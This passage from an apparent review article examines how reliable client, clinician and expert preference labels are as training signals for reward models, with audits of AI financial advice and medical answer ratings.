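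Advice was less stable for younger clients, with an average swing of 20 points for households under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and a given change also had a larger effect on the models' advice to them, partly because the models limited older clients' recommended stock holdings regardless of their answers.

The audit measured the advice of finished assistants and did not examine any reward model. But a reward model that takes the client's answer as part of its input would have the same problem. If annotators treat "comfortable with risk" as an exact fact, the reward model will learn to do the same from their labels.

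### How far should advice follow one answer?

Advice should change when a client's attitude changes. To estimate how much of a change in her answer reflects her attitude, Bakshi and colleagues used a formula from classical test theory, the branch of statistics that deals with errors in exams and questionnaires. It combines the client's answer with what one would predict from the other facts about her:

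estimated attitude = prediction + λ × (answer − prediction)

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here ρ is the reliability of the answers, the share of their variation that comes from real differences in attitude. R² is the share that age, wealth and the other facts predict. In the US survey, ρ is 0.47 and R² is 0.21, so λ is 0.26/0.79, or about 0.33. Only about a third of the variation that those facts don't predict reflects attitude.

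Suppose the facts about the 68-year-old predict an answer of 1.8 on a scale from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk), and she answers 3. Her estimated attitude is 1.8 + 0.33 × 1.2, or about 2.2. If she had answered 2 on another day, the estimate would have been about 1.9, because a one-point change in her answer moves the estimate by a third of a point.

By this standard, the models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times too far. That figure depends on five assumptions:

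- The answer equals the client's attitude plus noise, and the noise is unrelated to the attitude.
- The noise is also unrelated to the other facts about the client.
- The recommended share of stocks changes in a straight line with the answer and the facts.
- The retest correlation measures the answer's reliability.
- When a prompt describes the answers as very reliable, the model's response shows how it would treat a client's true attitude.

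The retest correlation treats every changed answer as an error, although some people had good reason to change their minds between 2007 and 2009. If the true reliability is 0.57, as in the six-month study, the models overreact by a factor of 1.8 to 2.4. If it is 0.8, higher than the researchers had seen for any single question, six models still overreact by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reacts by about the right amount.

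The last assumption is harder to check. When the researchers added a note that the answers were very reliable, five of the seven models responded almost exactly as they had without it. They may already have been taking the answers at face value, or they may have ignored the note and kept discounting the answers, in which case the audit overstates the problem.

Even if every assumption holds, the formula only measures whether a model's advice is consistent with the model's own standard for how attitude should affect a portfolio. It can't show which portfolio is right. The 10-to-16-point swing doesn't depend on any of these assumptions.

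### Correcting the client or asking her

Bakshi and colleagues tried to correct for unreliable answers by telling the models that about four in ten people choose a different answer a couple of years later. The average swing fell by 4 to 9 points for six models, but the advice also moved towards a generic middle portfolio. For clients who had said they were unwilling to take any risk, the models recommended 22% in stocks on average, up from 4%.

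That change may be a useful correction if the client ticked the wrong box, but if she meant what she said, the adviser has overridden her decision about her own money. The adviser can't tell which from a single answer. The λ formula has a milder version of this problem because it pulls each person towards what is typical of people in similar circumstances, and a client may reasonably object that her attitude to risk is hers to state.

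An adviser can question the 68-year-old's risk capacity without claiming to know her feelings better than she does, by pointing out that her plan could leave her without the $250,000 she needs. Using her age to decide that she can't really be comfortable with risk is much harder to justify.

Asking again respects the client's choice and provides better data. The researchers tested this on 200 of the households with a scripted exchange. Each client's new answer was one level away from the previous one, and the adviser asked about it. In one version, the client said she had picked the wrong statement and her old answer still held. In another, she confirmed the change was deliberate.

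Without the question, the one-level change moved the advice by 33.5 points on average. This is higher than the swing in the main audit because here every client's answer changed. With the question, the swing fell to 1.9 points for clients who corrected their answer, while the advice for clients who confirmed the change moved slightly more than before. The note about unreliable answers did much worse, leaving a swing of 17.8 points and removing about half of the response to changes clients had confirmed.

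The researchers supplied the question in this test, and the replies were perfectly clear. In practice, a client may hesitate or contradict herself, and an assistant may not ask, especially if the annotators who helped train it preferred confident answers over clarifying questions. Putting the same question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well, which suggests that the advice became steadier because of the extra information rather than the conversation.

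Averaging the answers to several questions can also reduce the noise, but only if the questions all measure the same attitude. By a standard formula, three equally good questions would raise the reliability from 0.47 to 3 × 0.47 / (1 + 2 × 0.47), or 0.73. But when the researchers added three questions about how likely the client was to make particular investments, the advice became more cautious and varied less between clients. For six of the seven models, the advice was no more stable relative to that smaller variation.

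## Do experts' rankings track what their profession requires?

Clients' statements about risk are noisy, so a developer might ask professionals which advice is better. A financial planner knows to look for the 18 months, and a doctor knows to ask about bleeding ulcers before recommending ibuprofen. Experts should therefore avoid some mistakes other annotators make. But they won't necessarily apply the professional standards they know when picking the better of two texts, and experts in the same field may hold different standards.

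### What an expert's label is supposed to mean

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles an annotator can play: extension, evidence and authority. In the extension role, annotators try to choose as the designers would. In the evidence role, their judgements are information about a fact or about the views of a community. In the authority role, they have the standing to decide, as a legislature does, and the developer should follow their choice even when the developer disagrees with it.

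The role affects whom a developer should hire and what to do when annotators disagree:

| What the label is | Whom to ask | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' judgement | People who choose as the designers would | As noise |
| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant expertise | As a sign that someone may be wrong |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | As part of the answer, so keep the percentages |
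| Exercise of authority | A random, representative group | Settle it by a fair procedure, such as majority rule |

Ouyang and colleagues chose extension for InstructGPT. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they selected contractors partly for agreeing with them. Selecting for agreement makes sense for matters of style. But Coyne treats the correct dose of a drug as a question of fact, and a developer that screens out doctors for disagreeing with its answers may exclude the ones who are right.

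A single comparison can mix these roles. When a planner compares two plans for the 68-year-old, it is a fact that one of them leaves her short of $250,000. The developer decides how formal the answer should sound. The client has partial say over how much volatility to accept with any money she doesn't need soon, though this differs from the authority Coyne describes, which comes from representing the public. A vote for one plan doesn't show which of these questions the planner was answering. Coyne therefore recommends collecting separate labels for separate qualities, with annotators and instructions suited to each, but leaves open how to weigh the results against each other.

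### Clinicians' choices and their own safety ratings

If clinicians' choices between answers are evidence about medical safety, they should agree with the same clinicians' safety ratings. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, tested this with data from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians evaluate language models' answers to medical questions. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons between answers from 13 models, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, where −1 or lower means a clinically meaningful failure. The paper concludes that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety. An earlier workshop version, *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, reached the same conclusion from 18,685 comparisons by 736 clinicians, but it is probably not independent confirmation.

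The most direct evidence comes from 5,168 comparisons with complete ratings, in which the same clinician chose an answer and rated both. For harmlessness, the chosen answer was strictly worse in 4.0% of votes and no better in 46.0%. "No better" includes ties, and separating them out changes the picture:

| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher | Same rating | Chosen answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
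| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

When clinicians rated one answer as less harmful than the other, they preferred it 93% of the time. When they rated one as more accurate, they preferred it 97% of the time. These percentages may be inflated, since a clinician who likes an answer may rate it higher on everything, but they don't indicate that clinicians often sacrifice safety for style.

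The ties are harder to interpret because the 42.0% includes pairs in which both answers are harmless and pairs in which both are harmful. If both are harmless, a clinician can reasonably choose the clearer one, but if both are harmful, the choice doesn't record the harm. In 19.8% of votes, the chosen answer had no advantage on any safety criterion the clinician rated.

Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict the choices from the differences between the two answers. They measured success with a pseudo-R², the fraction by which a set of features reduces the average loss compared with guessing 50–50. Guessing has an average loss of 0.69 per comparison. Ratings of harmlessness and accuracy reached a pseudo-R² of 0.551 (average loss 0.31). "Surface" features, meaning length and the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness, reached 0.588 (loss 0.29). All the features together reached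 0.731 (loss 0.19).

The paper concludes from this that surface features outweigh safety, but a lead of 0.037 is weak support. The surface group includes completeness, which affects safety in medicine because an answer that leaves out a warning sign is unsafe. The surface group can also fit the data more flexibly because it has three features and the safety group has only two. And adding all the other features to the safety ratings raises the pseudo-R² by only 0.18, so the safety ratings already explain most of what the surface features explain.

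Presentation does matter to clinicians, though. On MOOVE, winning answers tended to be longer. On another platform for clinicians, the most common reason for preferring an answer was "depth and detail" (32%), according to Stanford HAI's *MedArena*. The platform's research paper, *MedArena* (2026), found that bold text and lists also influenced choices, and warned that persuasive wrong answers could win. Clinicians on the platform spent an average of 2.5 minutes on each pair, but half of the comparisons took 55 seconds or less. Detail can be clinically valuable, so these findings don't show that the longer answers were worse.

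### Do the preferred models fail less often?

Elhassan and colleagues also compared whole models, using Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the votes and each model's harmlessness failure rate, the share of its harmlessness ratings that were −1 or lower. Their figure shows a correlation of −0.61, or −0.64 when calculated from ranks. If the correlations use preference scores, the preferred models tended to fail less often, which would contradict the paper's conclusion. If they use rank numbers, with 1 for the most preferred model, the preferred models tended to fail more often.

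The paper's own table of results supports neither reading. Across the 12 models it lists, the recalculated correlation between preference score and harmlessness failures is −0.06, whether raw values or ranks are used. For accuracy failures, the correlation of the raw values is −0.17. A result near zero fits the claim that preference doesn't track safety, but 12 models are too few to establish it, since the usual 95% confidence interval for the harmlessness correlation runs from about −0.61 to 0.53.

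The models also received different cases. Those that can process images more often had to interpret difficult images such as electrocardiograms, where 89.9% of answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy, compared with 3.6% in reproductive health. A model can therefore look dangerous because of the cases it received, and Elhassan and colleagues warn against using their table as a safety ranking.

The paper's main example is also weaker than it sounds. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, had a harmlessness failure rate of 18.0%, compared with 7.2% for "a more conservative model", Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came second in preference. Llama 3.3 70B would have been a better example, since it failed only 6.8% of the time but came second to last in preference.

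The harmlessness failure rates by case length don't match the table either. Elhassan and colleagues report 22.0% for short cases and 36.9% for long ones, yet no model in the table exceeds 18.0%. Unless the one model missing from the table failed far more often than the rest, the two analyses must have used different data or definitions.

Comparisons within pairs avoid the problem of unequal cases because both answers respond to the same question. They support a narrower conclusion than the one in the paper's title. Clinicians seldom choose the answer they rate as more harmful, but their choice often provides no information about harm.

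Elhassan and colleagues propose reversing a vote if the clinician rated the losing answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. In the subset with complete ratings, this would change at most about 6% of the votes and would not affect ties. A developer who wants a reward model to learn about harm could instead train it on the ratings themselves, much as Dai and colleagues trained their cost model on separate safety labels.

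### Experts with different standards

Two clinicians may rate the same answers differently, even if each one's choices match their own ratings. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four language models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and ADHD. After a 90-minute session to practise and discuss the scale, the psychiatrists worked alone and scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

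Agreement among the three psychiatrists was poor. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. A common guideline calls anything below 0.40 poor. Averaging their ratings raised the correlation to between 0.22 and 0.56.

The psychiatrists agreed least on boundaries, meaning how clearly a response states the limits of an AI system. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was −0.203 for this factor. Interviews showed that the psychiatrists used different standards. Psychiatrist C gave high marks only to responses that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of responses a 2. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.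 Of the 170 responses that A scored 4, C scored 163 as 2. Averaging their scores would give those 163 responses a 3, which neither psychiatrist gave.

Psychiatrist B cared most about whether a response would lead someone to seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure if it made the person close the chat. All three positions are defensible, so more practice with the scale might not make their scores agree. In Coyne's terms, some of this disagreement isn't about a medical fact. Whether an assistant must always announce that it is an AI is partly a question of policy, and averaging the scores settles that question without anyone deciding it.

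The psychiatrists gave ratings, and they might have agreed more if they had ranked the responses. Suppose one psychiatrist gives half the responses a 4 and the other half a 5, while a stricter colleague gives the same two groups a 2 and a 3. They will choose the same response whenever they compare one from each group. Yet a version of alpha based on squared differences would be −0.6, because their scores for each response are 2 points apart. Comparing responses removes a constant difference in strictness, so it would remove some of the disagreement between A and C, but the differences in what the psychiatrists value would remain.

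Jafari and colleagues report that disagreement was greatest on the most safety-critical topics. The average deviation between raters was 0.602 points for responses that might reinforce hallucinations, 0.598 for those that might support suicidal thoughts, and 0.461 for those about ADHD. The difference between the suicide and ADHD figures is small on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.26. The harm scores are also hard to interpret, because the paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor but takes C's harm averages of 4.7 to 4.8 to mean that C saw the most harm.

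In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), by contrast, clinicians agreed with one another more on safety than on overall preference. On safety, an individual clinician matched the majority of the others 80.0% of the time. So experts may not always disagree most about safety, and a sample of three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't show how common such disagreements are among experts.

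When a developer pools such labels, which psychiatrist gave each one becomes hidden context. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start, and recording it with their ratings. They also suggest treating strong disagreement as a reason for human review or more cautious behaviour.

### Criteria that experts cannot fully state

A developer could also ask experts to write down how they judge. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) used 438 business proposals to test whether this helps a language model imitate the experts. Nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, had scored proposals on six dimensions, including technical validity and innovativeness. They later described their backgrounds and their criteria for each dimension in a questionnaire, and explained their scores for several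 examples.

The researchers then adapted Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to each expert using model editing, which makes targeted changes to a model's weights. With only the expert's background, the edited models gave the same score as the expert 29.4% of the time, averaged over the nine experts. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered the rate for seven experts, raised it for one and made no difference for the other. The average fell to 26.3%, and then to 24.3% when the explained examples were also added.

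One explanation is that the experts rely on tacit knowledge, which they can apply but can't fully describe. Another is that they wrote their criteria after scoring, so the descriptions may be rationalisations. The editing technique could also be at fault, since Lin and colleagues tried only one, on one small model. Pitis and colleagues found that a stated criterion helped models a great deal, but in their examples the criterion was written to decide the answer. Real experts' criteria may leave out much of what determines their scores.

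Some dimensions were far easier to imitate than others. Across experts and different amounts of editing, accuracy averaged 36.4% for technical validity and 4.1% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues suggest that a reader can judge technical validity mostly from the proposal, whereas judging innovativeness depends on outside knowledge and values. If the same is true of financial advice, a planner's check on the cash reserve should be easier to learn than their view of how ambitious the rest of the portfolio should be.

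When the experts re-evaluated cases about three months later, they gave the same score in only 37.5% of them and a score one point higher or lower in the rest. Lin and colleagues don't report the number of cases, and the percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so this is weak evidence about how consistent experts' scores are over time.

### Labels with no stable preference behind them

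Survey researchers have long known that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some preference labels have the same problem. They distinguish four cases:

- The annotator has no real view but answers anyway, which survey researchers call a non-attitude.
- The annotator forms a view on the spot, and it depends on whatever stands out at that moment.
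- The answer is an artefact of the task, for example because the annotator misread it.
- The annotator has a genuine preference, though it may not be fully settled.

The researchers looked for examples among people who had rated the same content more than once in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. The researchers classified 44 cases in which the rating of identical content had changed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to views formed on the spot, four to task artefacts and one to an unsettled but genuine preference. Since they selected these cases for being inconsistent, the proportions don't apply to preference labels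 in general.

Wording had a similar effect in PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are. When the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 15 points out of 100 in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One annotator rated one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and another such request 0.

Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, because the more consistent annotators tended to rate prompts as more harmful. This doesn't prove the new verdicts are better, since someone who rated every prompt 100 would be perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering improves reward models.

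The raters weren't selected for professional expertise, so the percentages are weak evidence of how doctors or lawyers rank answers. But the distinction is useful for specialised work. An annotator who doesn't know when ibuprofen is dangerous may sincerely prefer one answer for its clarity and have no view on whether it is safe. Their label looks the same as one from a doctor who checked the answer's safety. Repeating questions would help a developer find annotators who are guessing, but not those who are consistently wrong.

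### Learning from what clinicians do

A developer could learn from decisions clinicians make at work instead of asking them to compare texts. Hospitals and clinics already use software that recommends treatments or warns about drugs, and clinicians often overrule it. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. The paper proposes treating each override as a preference pair, with the clinician's action as the winner and the system's recommendation as the loser. Each choice affects a real patient, whose outcome the developer can later check.

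An override doesn't always mean that the recommendation was bad, so the proposal sorts overrides by cause:

| Cause | Example | What the developer should update |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | The patient has said they don't take their tablets, but the record doesn't show it | The patient information given to the model |
| Clinical judgement | An experienced doctor rejects a drug because of a high potassium level | The reward model |
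| Workflow | There is no time to counsel the patient today | Nothing |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The information about the clinic's rules |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started a patient on this drug | The estimate of the clinician's skill |

The last cause can make a reward model learn the opposite of what it should. Suppose a heart-failure drug is the right choice, but 70 of 100 clinicians refer the patient to a specialist because they lack experience with the drug. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model would score the referral higher, and the system would eventually stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias.

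Their remedy is to give more weight to clinicians with more skill in the relevant area. If κ is a clinician's estimated skill from 0 to 1, then

P(clinician prefers own action to recommendation) = σ(β(κ) × (R(own action) − R(recommendation)))

β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ

R is the reward model's score given the patient's state and the clinic's payment arrangements, and β₀ and β₁ are positive constants. A larger β means choices follow the scores more closely. If the clinician's own action scores 1 point higher, a clinician with β = 1 prefers it 73% of the time, and one with β = 3 prefers it 95% of the time. Training also multiplies each clinician's contribution to the loss by β.

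Whether this corrects the bias depends on how much more weight the skilled clinicians' choices get. If each counts three times as much as an inexperienced clinician's, the 30 who accept the drug outweigh the 70 who don't, by 90 to 70. If each counts only twice as much, the 70 still outweigh the 30, by 70 to 60.

Estimating skill is also difficult. The method alternates between fitting the reward model and estimating each clinician's skill from how well the model predicts their choices, so a doctor who is right when most colleagues are wrong could look unskilled. Singh and colleagues propose checking the fitted model against patients' outcomes, but this needs careful causal analysis because sicker patients may receive different treatments and do worse for other reasons. If the system wrongly stops making a recommendation, clinicians can no longer accept or override it, so their responses no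 longer provide the data that would expose the mistake.

Payment can distort the choices too. A clinic that earns money for each visit has a reason to refer a patient elsewhere in its network instead of starting treatment. Singh and colleagues therefore include payment arrangements in the model's input, and argue that the best data would come from clinics whose income depends on patients' results.

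They developed the framework while working on a live system at their company, Altitude, but report no results from it. They say validation is under way. Until they publish the results, this work provides no evidence that overrides produce a better reward model than clinicians' comparisons of written answers.

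## In financial advice, do people prefer the answers that suit them?

Clinicians and financial planners know what their profession requires, but most clients don't. Client ratings are still among the cheapest feedback a developer can collect, and they would make good training data if clients preferred the advisers whose advice suited them.

### Sixty people and four stocks

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory study of this question with 60 valid participants. Each participant played one of three investors, such as a cautious one who wants regular dividends from well-established companies. Participants read a story of 150 to 200 words about their investor and had to work out three preferences from it. An AI adviser built on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model, asked about these preferences. Participants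 then discussed four stocks with the adviser, one at a time, and ranked them by how much they wanted to invest in each.

A financial expert had already scored each stock from 0 to 3, with one point for each preference it met. The researchers used Spearman's correlation to measure how closely the two rankings agreed, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. With four stocks and no ties, swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation to 0.8.

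One group of 29 people compared an adviser that received a summary of the client's preferences with one that didn't. Another group of 31 compared two personalised advisers, one told to act extroverted and the other conscientious.

| Adviser | All participants | Adviser had understood the client | Adviser had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not personalised | 0.11 | – | – |
| Personalised | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
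| Personalised, extroverted | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 |
| Personalised, conscientious | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

An adviser counted as having understood the client if its summary captured more than half of the preferences. The AI advisers captured 70% of the preferences on average, compared with 85% for a human expert. With the investor who likes risk and looks for undervalued companies, they captured only 53%, about the same as guessing.

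Takayanagi and colleagues conclude from the −0.23 that an adviser that misunderstands its clients steers them towards the wrong stocks. But some participants confused basic terms, such as growth stocks and value stocks. Someone who misread the story could misinform the adviser and also rank the stocks badly, even if the adviser had no influence on the ranking. Judging by the averages, the −0.23 also comes from only seven or eight people.

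### What the participants noticed

Participants rated each adviser from 1 to 7 on seven statements. For "The advisor understands my needs", the adviser that had no information about their needs scored 5.76 and the personalised one scored 5.72. Even when the personalised adviser had understood the client, the scores were 5.76 and 5.91, a difference that chance could easily explain. Agreement with the expert, however, was significantly higher (0.48 against 0.11). Across all participants, only the rating for providing the necessary financial knowledge differed significantly, at 5.52 without personalisation and 5.97 with it.

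The adviser's personality had a clearer effect. Participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser, which scored 5.46 against 4.89 for the conscientious one (p = 0.005). That difference would remain significant after a standard correction for asking seven questions. The paper's abstract also reports higher satisfaction with the extroverted adviser, but the scores of 5.58 and 5.27 do not differ significantly (p = 0.18).

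It is less certain that the extroverted adviser gave worse guidance. Takayanagi and colleagues treat the gap between 0.12 and 0.26 as real but report no significance test. If people ranked four stocks at random, the average correlation for a group of 31 would typically vary by about 0.10 in either direction, and the difference between two such averages by about 0.15. The observed difference of 0.14 could easily be due to chance.

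The transcripts still suggest a reason to take this result seriously. The extroverted adviser used more positive words, and the researchers observed that it dwelt on a stock's attractions and overlooked serious drawbacks. The conscientious adviser used more negative and uncertain language and gave a more balanced picture, but some participants found it less confident.

A reward model trained on these participants' preferred advisers would learn to favour the extroverted manner, but would learn almost nothing about whether advice suits the client. User ratings are therefore a poor training signal for suitability, at least in a setting like this one. The participants were role-playing and had no money at stake, so real clients might check more carefully whether the advice suits them. A stronger model might also make the difference between good and bad advice easier to see.

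### The same recommendation in different words

A larger experiment separated the wording of advice from its content. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) wrote advice for eight financial decisions in the style of an AI assistant, a certified planner and an online forum. The facts, figures, main reasoning and recommendation stayed the same across the three styles. Each of 285 US adults rated four pieces of advice for a fictional person.

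Although both versions made the same recommendation, participants rated the planner-style version as a better fit for that person's situation than the AI-style version, by 0.39 standard deviations overall and by 0.60 when no label identified the source. They also thought it less likely to cause financial harm. If the ratings follow bell curves, a gap of 0.60 means that a random rating of the planner-style version would be higher than one of the AI-style version about 66% of the time. If pairwise votes on fit split the same way, the planner style would have a Bradley–Terry lead of about 0.7.

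Labels could have a similar effect. The AI-style text was rated 0.47 standard deviations higher for fit when it was labelled as a planner's than when it had no label, though this was an exploratory comparison between different participants. In a separate task, participants ranked all three versions of advice on a decision they hadn't seen before. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026), a fuller account of the same experiment, reports that the planner style was still the favourite without labels.

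Part of this preference may be reasonable. The researchers generated the AI-style text first and wrote the other two versions by hand, and the styles differed in how they organised the reasoning as well as in tone. A clearer explanation helps a client check whether advice fits, but it doesn't make the recommendation fit any better. A label that records only the client's choice can't show whether the client chose an answer for its clearer explanation or its better-fitting recommendation.

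### Advice that follows one answer

The advice of finished assistants also has problems. Ross and Lo gave four GPT models the profiles of 1,000 invented clients and asked for portfolios chosen from 20 products. They varied age, income, debt, timeline, risk tolerance and other factors almost independently, so they could estimate the influence of each. For each type of investment, they then fitted a surrogate, a simpler model that predicts the recommended percentage from the client's profile.

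The surrogate assigns each factor a share of the predictive weight. If the shares are s₁ to s_k and add up to 1, the concentration index is

FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_k²

The index is 0.10 when ten factors have equal weight. It rises to 0.33 when one factor has 55% of the weight and the other nine split the rest equally, and to 0.78 when that one factor has 88%. The last figure matches the result for GPT-4o's stock recommendations, where stated risk tolerance had 88% of the weight and the surrogate explained 88% of the variation.

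| Share of weight on stated risk tolerance | Stocks | Bonds | Cash and savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 58% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 39% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 52% | Under 30% |

Ross and Lo summarise the share as 57–88% in most models. For stocks and bonds, that range fits GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Nano but not the other two. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, spread the weight more evenly. The amount of cash it recommended depended most on the client's liquid assets.

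Putting most of the weight on one client characteristic isn't always a fault. Having an education goal carried 73% of the weight in GPT-5.4's use of tax-advantaged accounts, which makes sense because one of the products was a college savings plan. An adviser can also obey a hard constraint every time and still appear to follow mainly risk tolerance. Suppose an adviser puts 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a client's money in stocks, depending on which of four equally common levels of risk tolerance the client states, but puts none in stocks if the client needs the money soon. If one client in 20 needs it soon, stated tolerance alone accounts for 76% of the variation in stock holdings.

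This doesn't explain GPT-4o's result, because about a quarter of the invented clients had a timeline of one to five years. If the adviser in the example kept a quarter of its clients out of stocks, the timeline would account for 56% of the variation and risk tolerance for only 33%. For GPT-4o, risk tolerance accounted for 88%, so the timeline had little influence. The test can't show what these models would do for the 68-year-old, because it would put her 18-month timeline in the same band as five years. Stated risk tolerance is also an unreliable guide, as the audit comparing clients' answers from 2007 and 2009 showed.

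Web search had mixed effects. It cut risk tolerance's share of the weight in GPT-4o's cash recommendations from 82% to 42%, but raised it in GPT-5.4 Mini's stock recommendations from 54% to 63%. The paper's text reports that the concentration index for GPT-4o's stock recommendations rose by 16% with web search. Its appendix contradicts this, since the largest share fell from 88% to 81%, which would limit the index to 0.69. All four models diversified more with search, but the portfolios of all three GPT-5.4 models became more similar across clients.

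With web search, GPT-5.4 Nano gave different clients more similar portfolios, with the average overlap between two clients rising from 0.33 to 0.42, where 1 means identical. Yet when Ross and Lo had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the written explanations, the judges preferred those written with search 87% of the time for relevance to the client's profile. An explanation can mention more of a client's circumstances even when the portfolio depends on them less, and a judge comparing two explanations for one client cannot detect this.

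### Lifetime advice compared with economic theory

Life-cycle theory gives economists a more detailed standard for financial advice, specifying how a person should save, spend and invest over a lifetime of uncertain income and returns. In *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), 1,000 US adults wrote requests for advice in their own words. The researchers sent these requests to GPT-5.2 and simulated people who followed its answers every year from age 22.

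Following the advice would bring most people closer to the theory than they are now. Nearly all the simulated people owned stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. The share in stocks fell with age after about 45. The model's answers also covered some needs that people had left out. Only 6% of respondents mentioned liquidity, but 84% of the answers did, usually by recommending an emergency fund.

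The details were less sound. The advice implied a yearly discount factor of 1.034, which means people would value spending next year more than the same spending now. More than 98% of recommended withdrawals in retirement were at or below the popular rule of thumb of 4% of savings, but the theory almost always called for more. After a job loss cut income by about half, recommended spending fell by a similar percentage even when the person had enough savings to cover the gap. The advice also rarely included rebalancing a portfolio after market movements changed its mix.

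Choukhmane and colleagues gave the model a structured prompt that listed the client's circumstances, stated economic assumptions and told it to act as a professional trained in life-cycle planning. The implied discount factor dropped to a more plausible 0.99, and spending became steadier after a job loss, but the model still didn't rebalance. Adding the client's figures to people's own requests changed much less, so missing facts were not the main problem. The model could give better spending advice when asked for life-cycle planning, but didn't by default. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model, showed similar patterns.

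The advice also varied with the user's stated gender, which shouldn't have mattered. When the researchers added "I am a woman" instead of "I am a man" to otherwise identical requests, the recommended share in diversified stock funds fell by about half a percentage point. What women wrote in their requests lowered it by about another point. These gaps are small in a single year, but advice based on women's requests led to 4.1% less wealth at age 60 than advice based on men's.

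Life-cycle theory is not the legal standard of suitability, and its exact recommendations depend on assumptions about preferences and markets. Someone who wants to leave money to their children might reasonably withdraw less than the theory suggests. A deep cut in spending is harder to defend for someone who saved for exactly that emergency.

### Choosing gambles for someone else

Researchers can also measure how models handle risk when no client has stated a preference. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a gamble, with even chances of a high or low payout, and a certain amount in between. They varied the certain amount to estimate each gamble's certainty equivalent, the amount that the model treats as equally good as the gamble.

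Most of the newer models were close to risk-neutral, and several chose the same way regardless of who received the tokens. For a gamble with an average payout of 10 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol's certainty equivalent was about 9.5 whether the tokens went to a person, another AI or the model itself. This counts as neutral because the sure amounts rose one token at a time. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious for people, with a certainty equivalent of 8.0 compared with 9.1 for itself. Five of the nine models made some distinction of this kind.

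Risk neutrality can be a serious mistake when someone needs a fixed sum. Suppose the 68-year-old needs $250,000 in 18 months, and can either have it for certain or take an even chance of $180,000 or $330,000. The gamble is worth $5,000 more on average, but it has a 50% chance of leaving her $70,000 short.

The models did respond to some contexts. In a scenario about a pension fund for schoolteachers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash became strongly risk-averse, although they were close to risk-neutral in nearly all the others. Rewording the question also changed cautious choices much less when the prompt gave a definite consequence for the low outcome, such as the closure of a bridge. An assistant might therefore handle the woman's deadline better if the prompt states what happens when she misses it, but the benchmark didn't test advice to individual clients.

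Mikaelson and colleagues do not determine which part of training produced these patterns. Older models also calculated average payouts correctly, but the details of the scenario more often overrode those calculations.

In an earlier study, *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) measured how fine-tuning changed a model's risk-taking. They asked a small Mistral model how much of $10 it would stake on an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it, and its average answer was $6.98. They then fine-tuned the model on part of a set of about 180 questions and answers meant to demonstrate harmless, helpful and honest behaviour. The average stake fell to $1.82, and when the researchers asked the model to describe its attitude to risk, about 98% of its answers were risk-averse.

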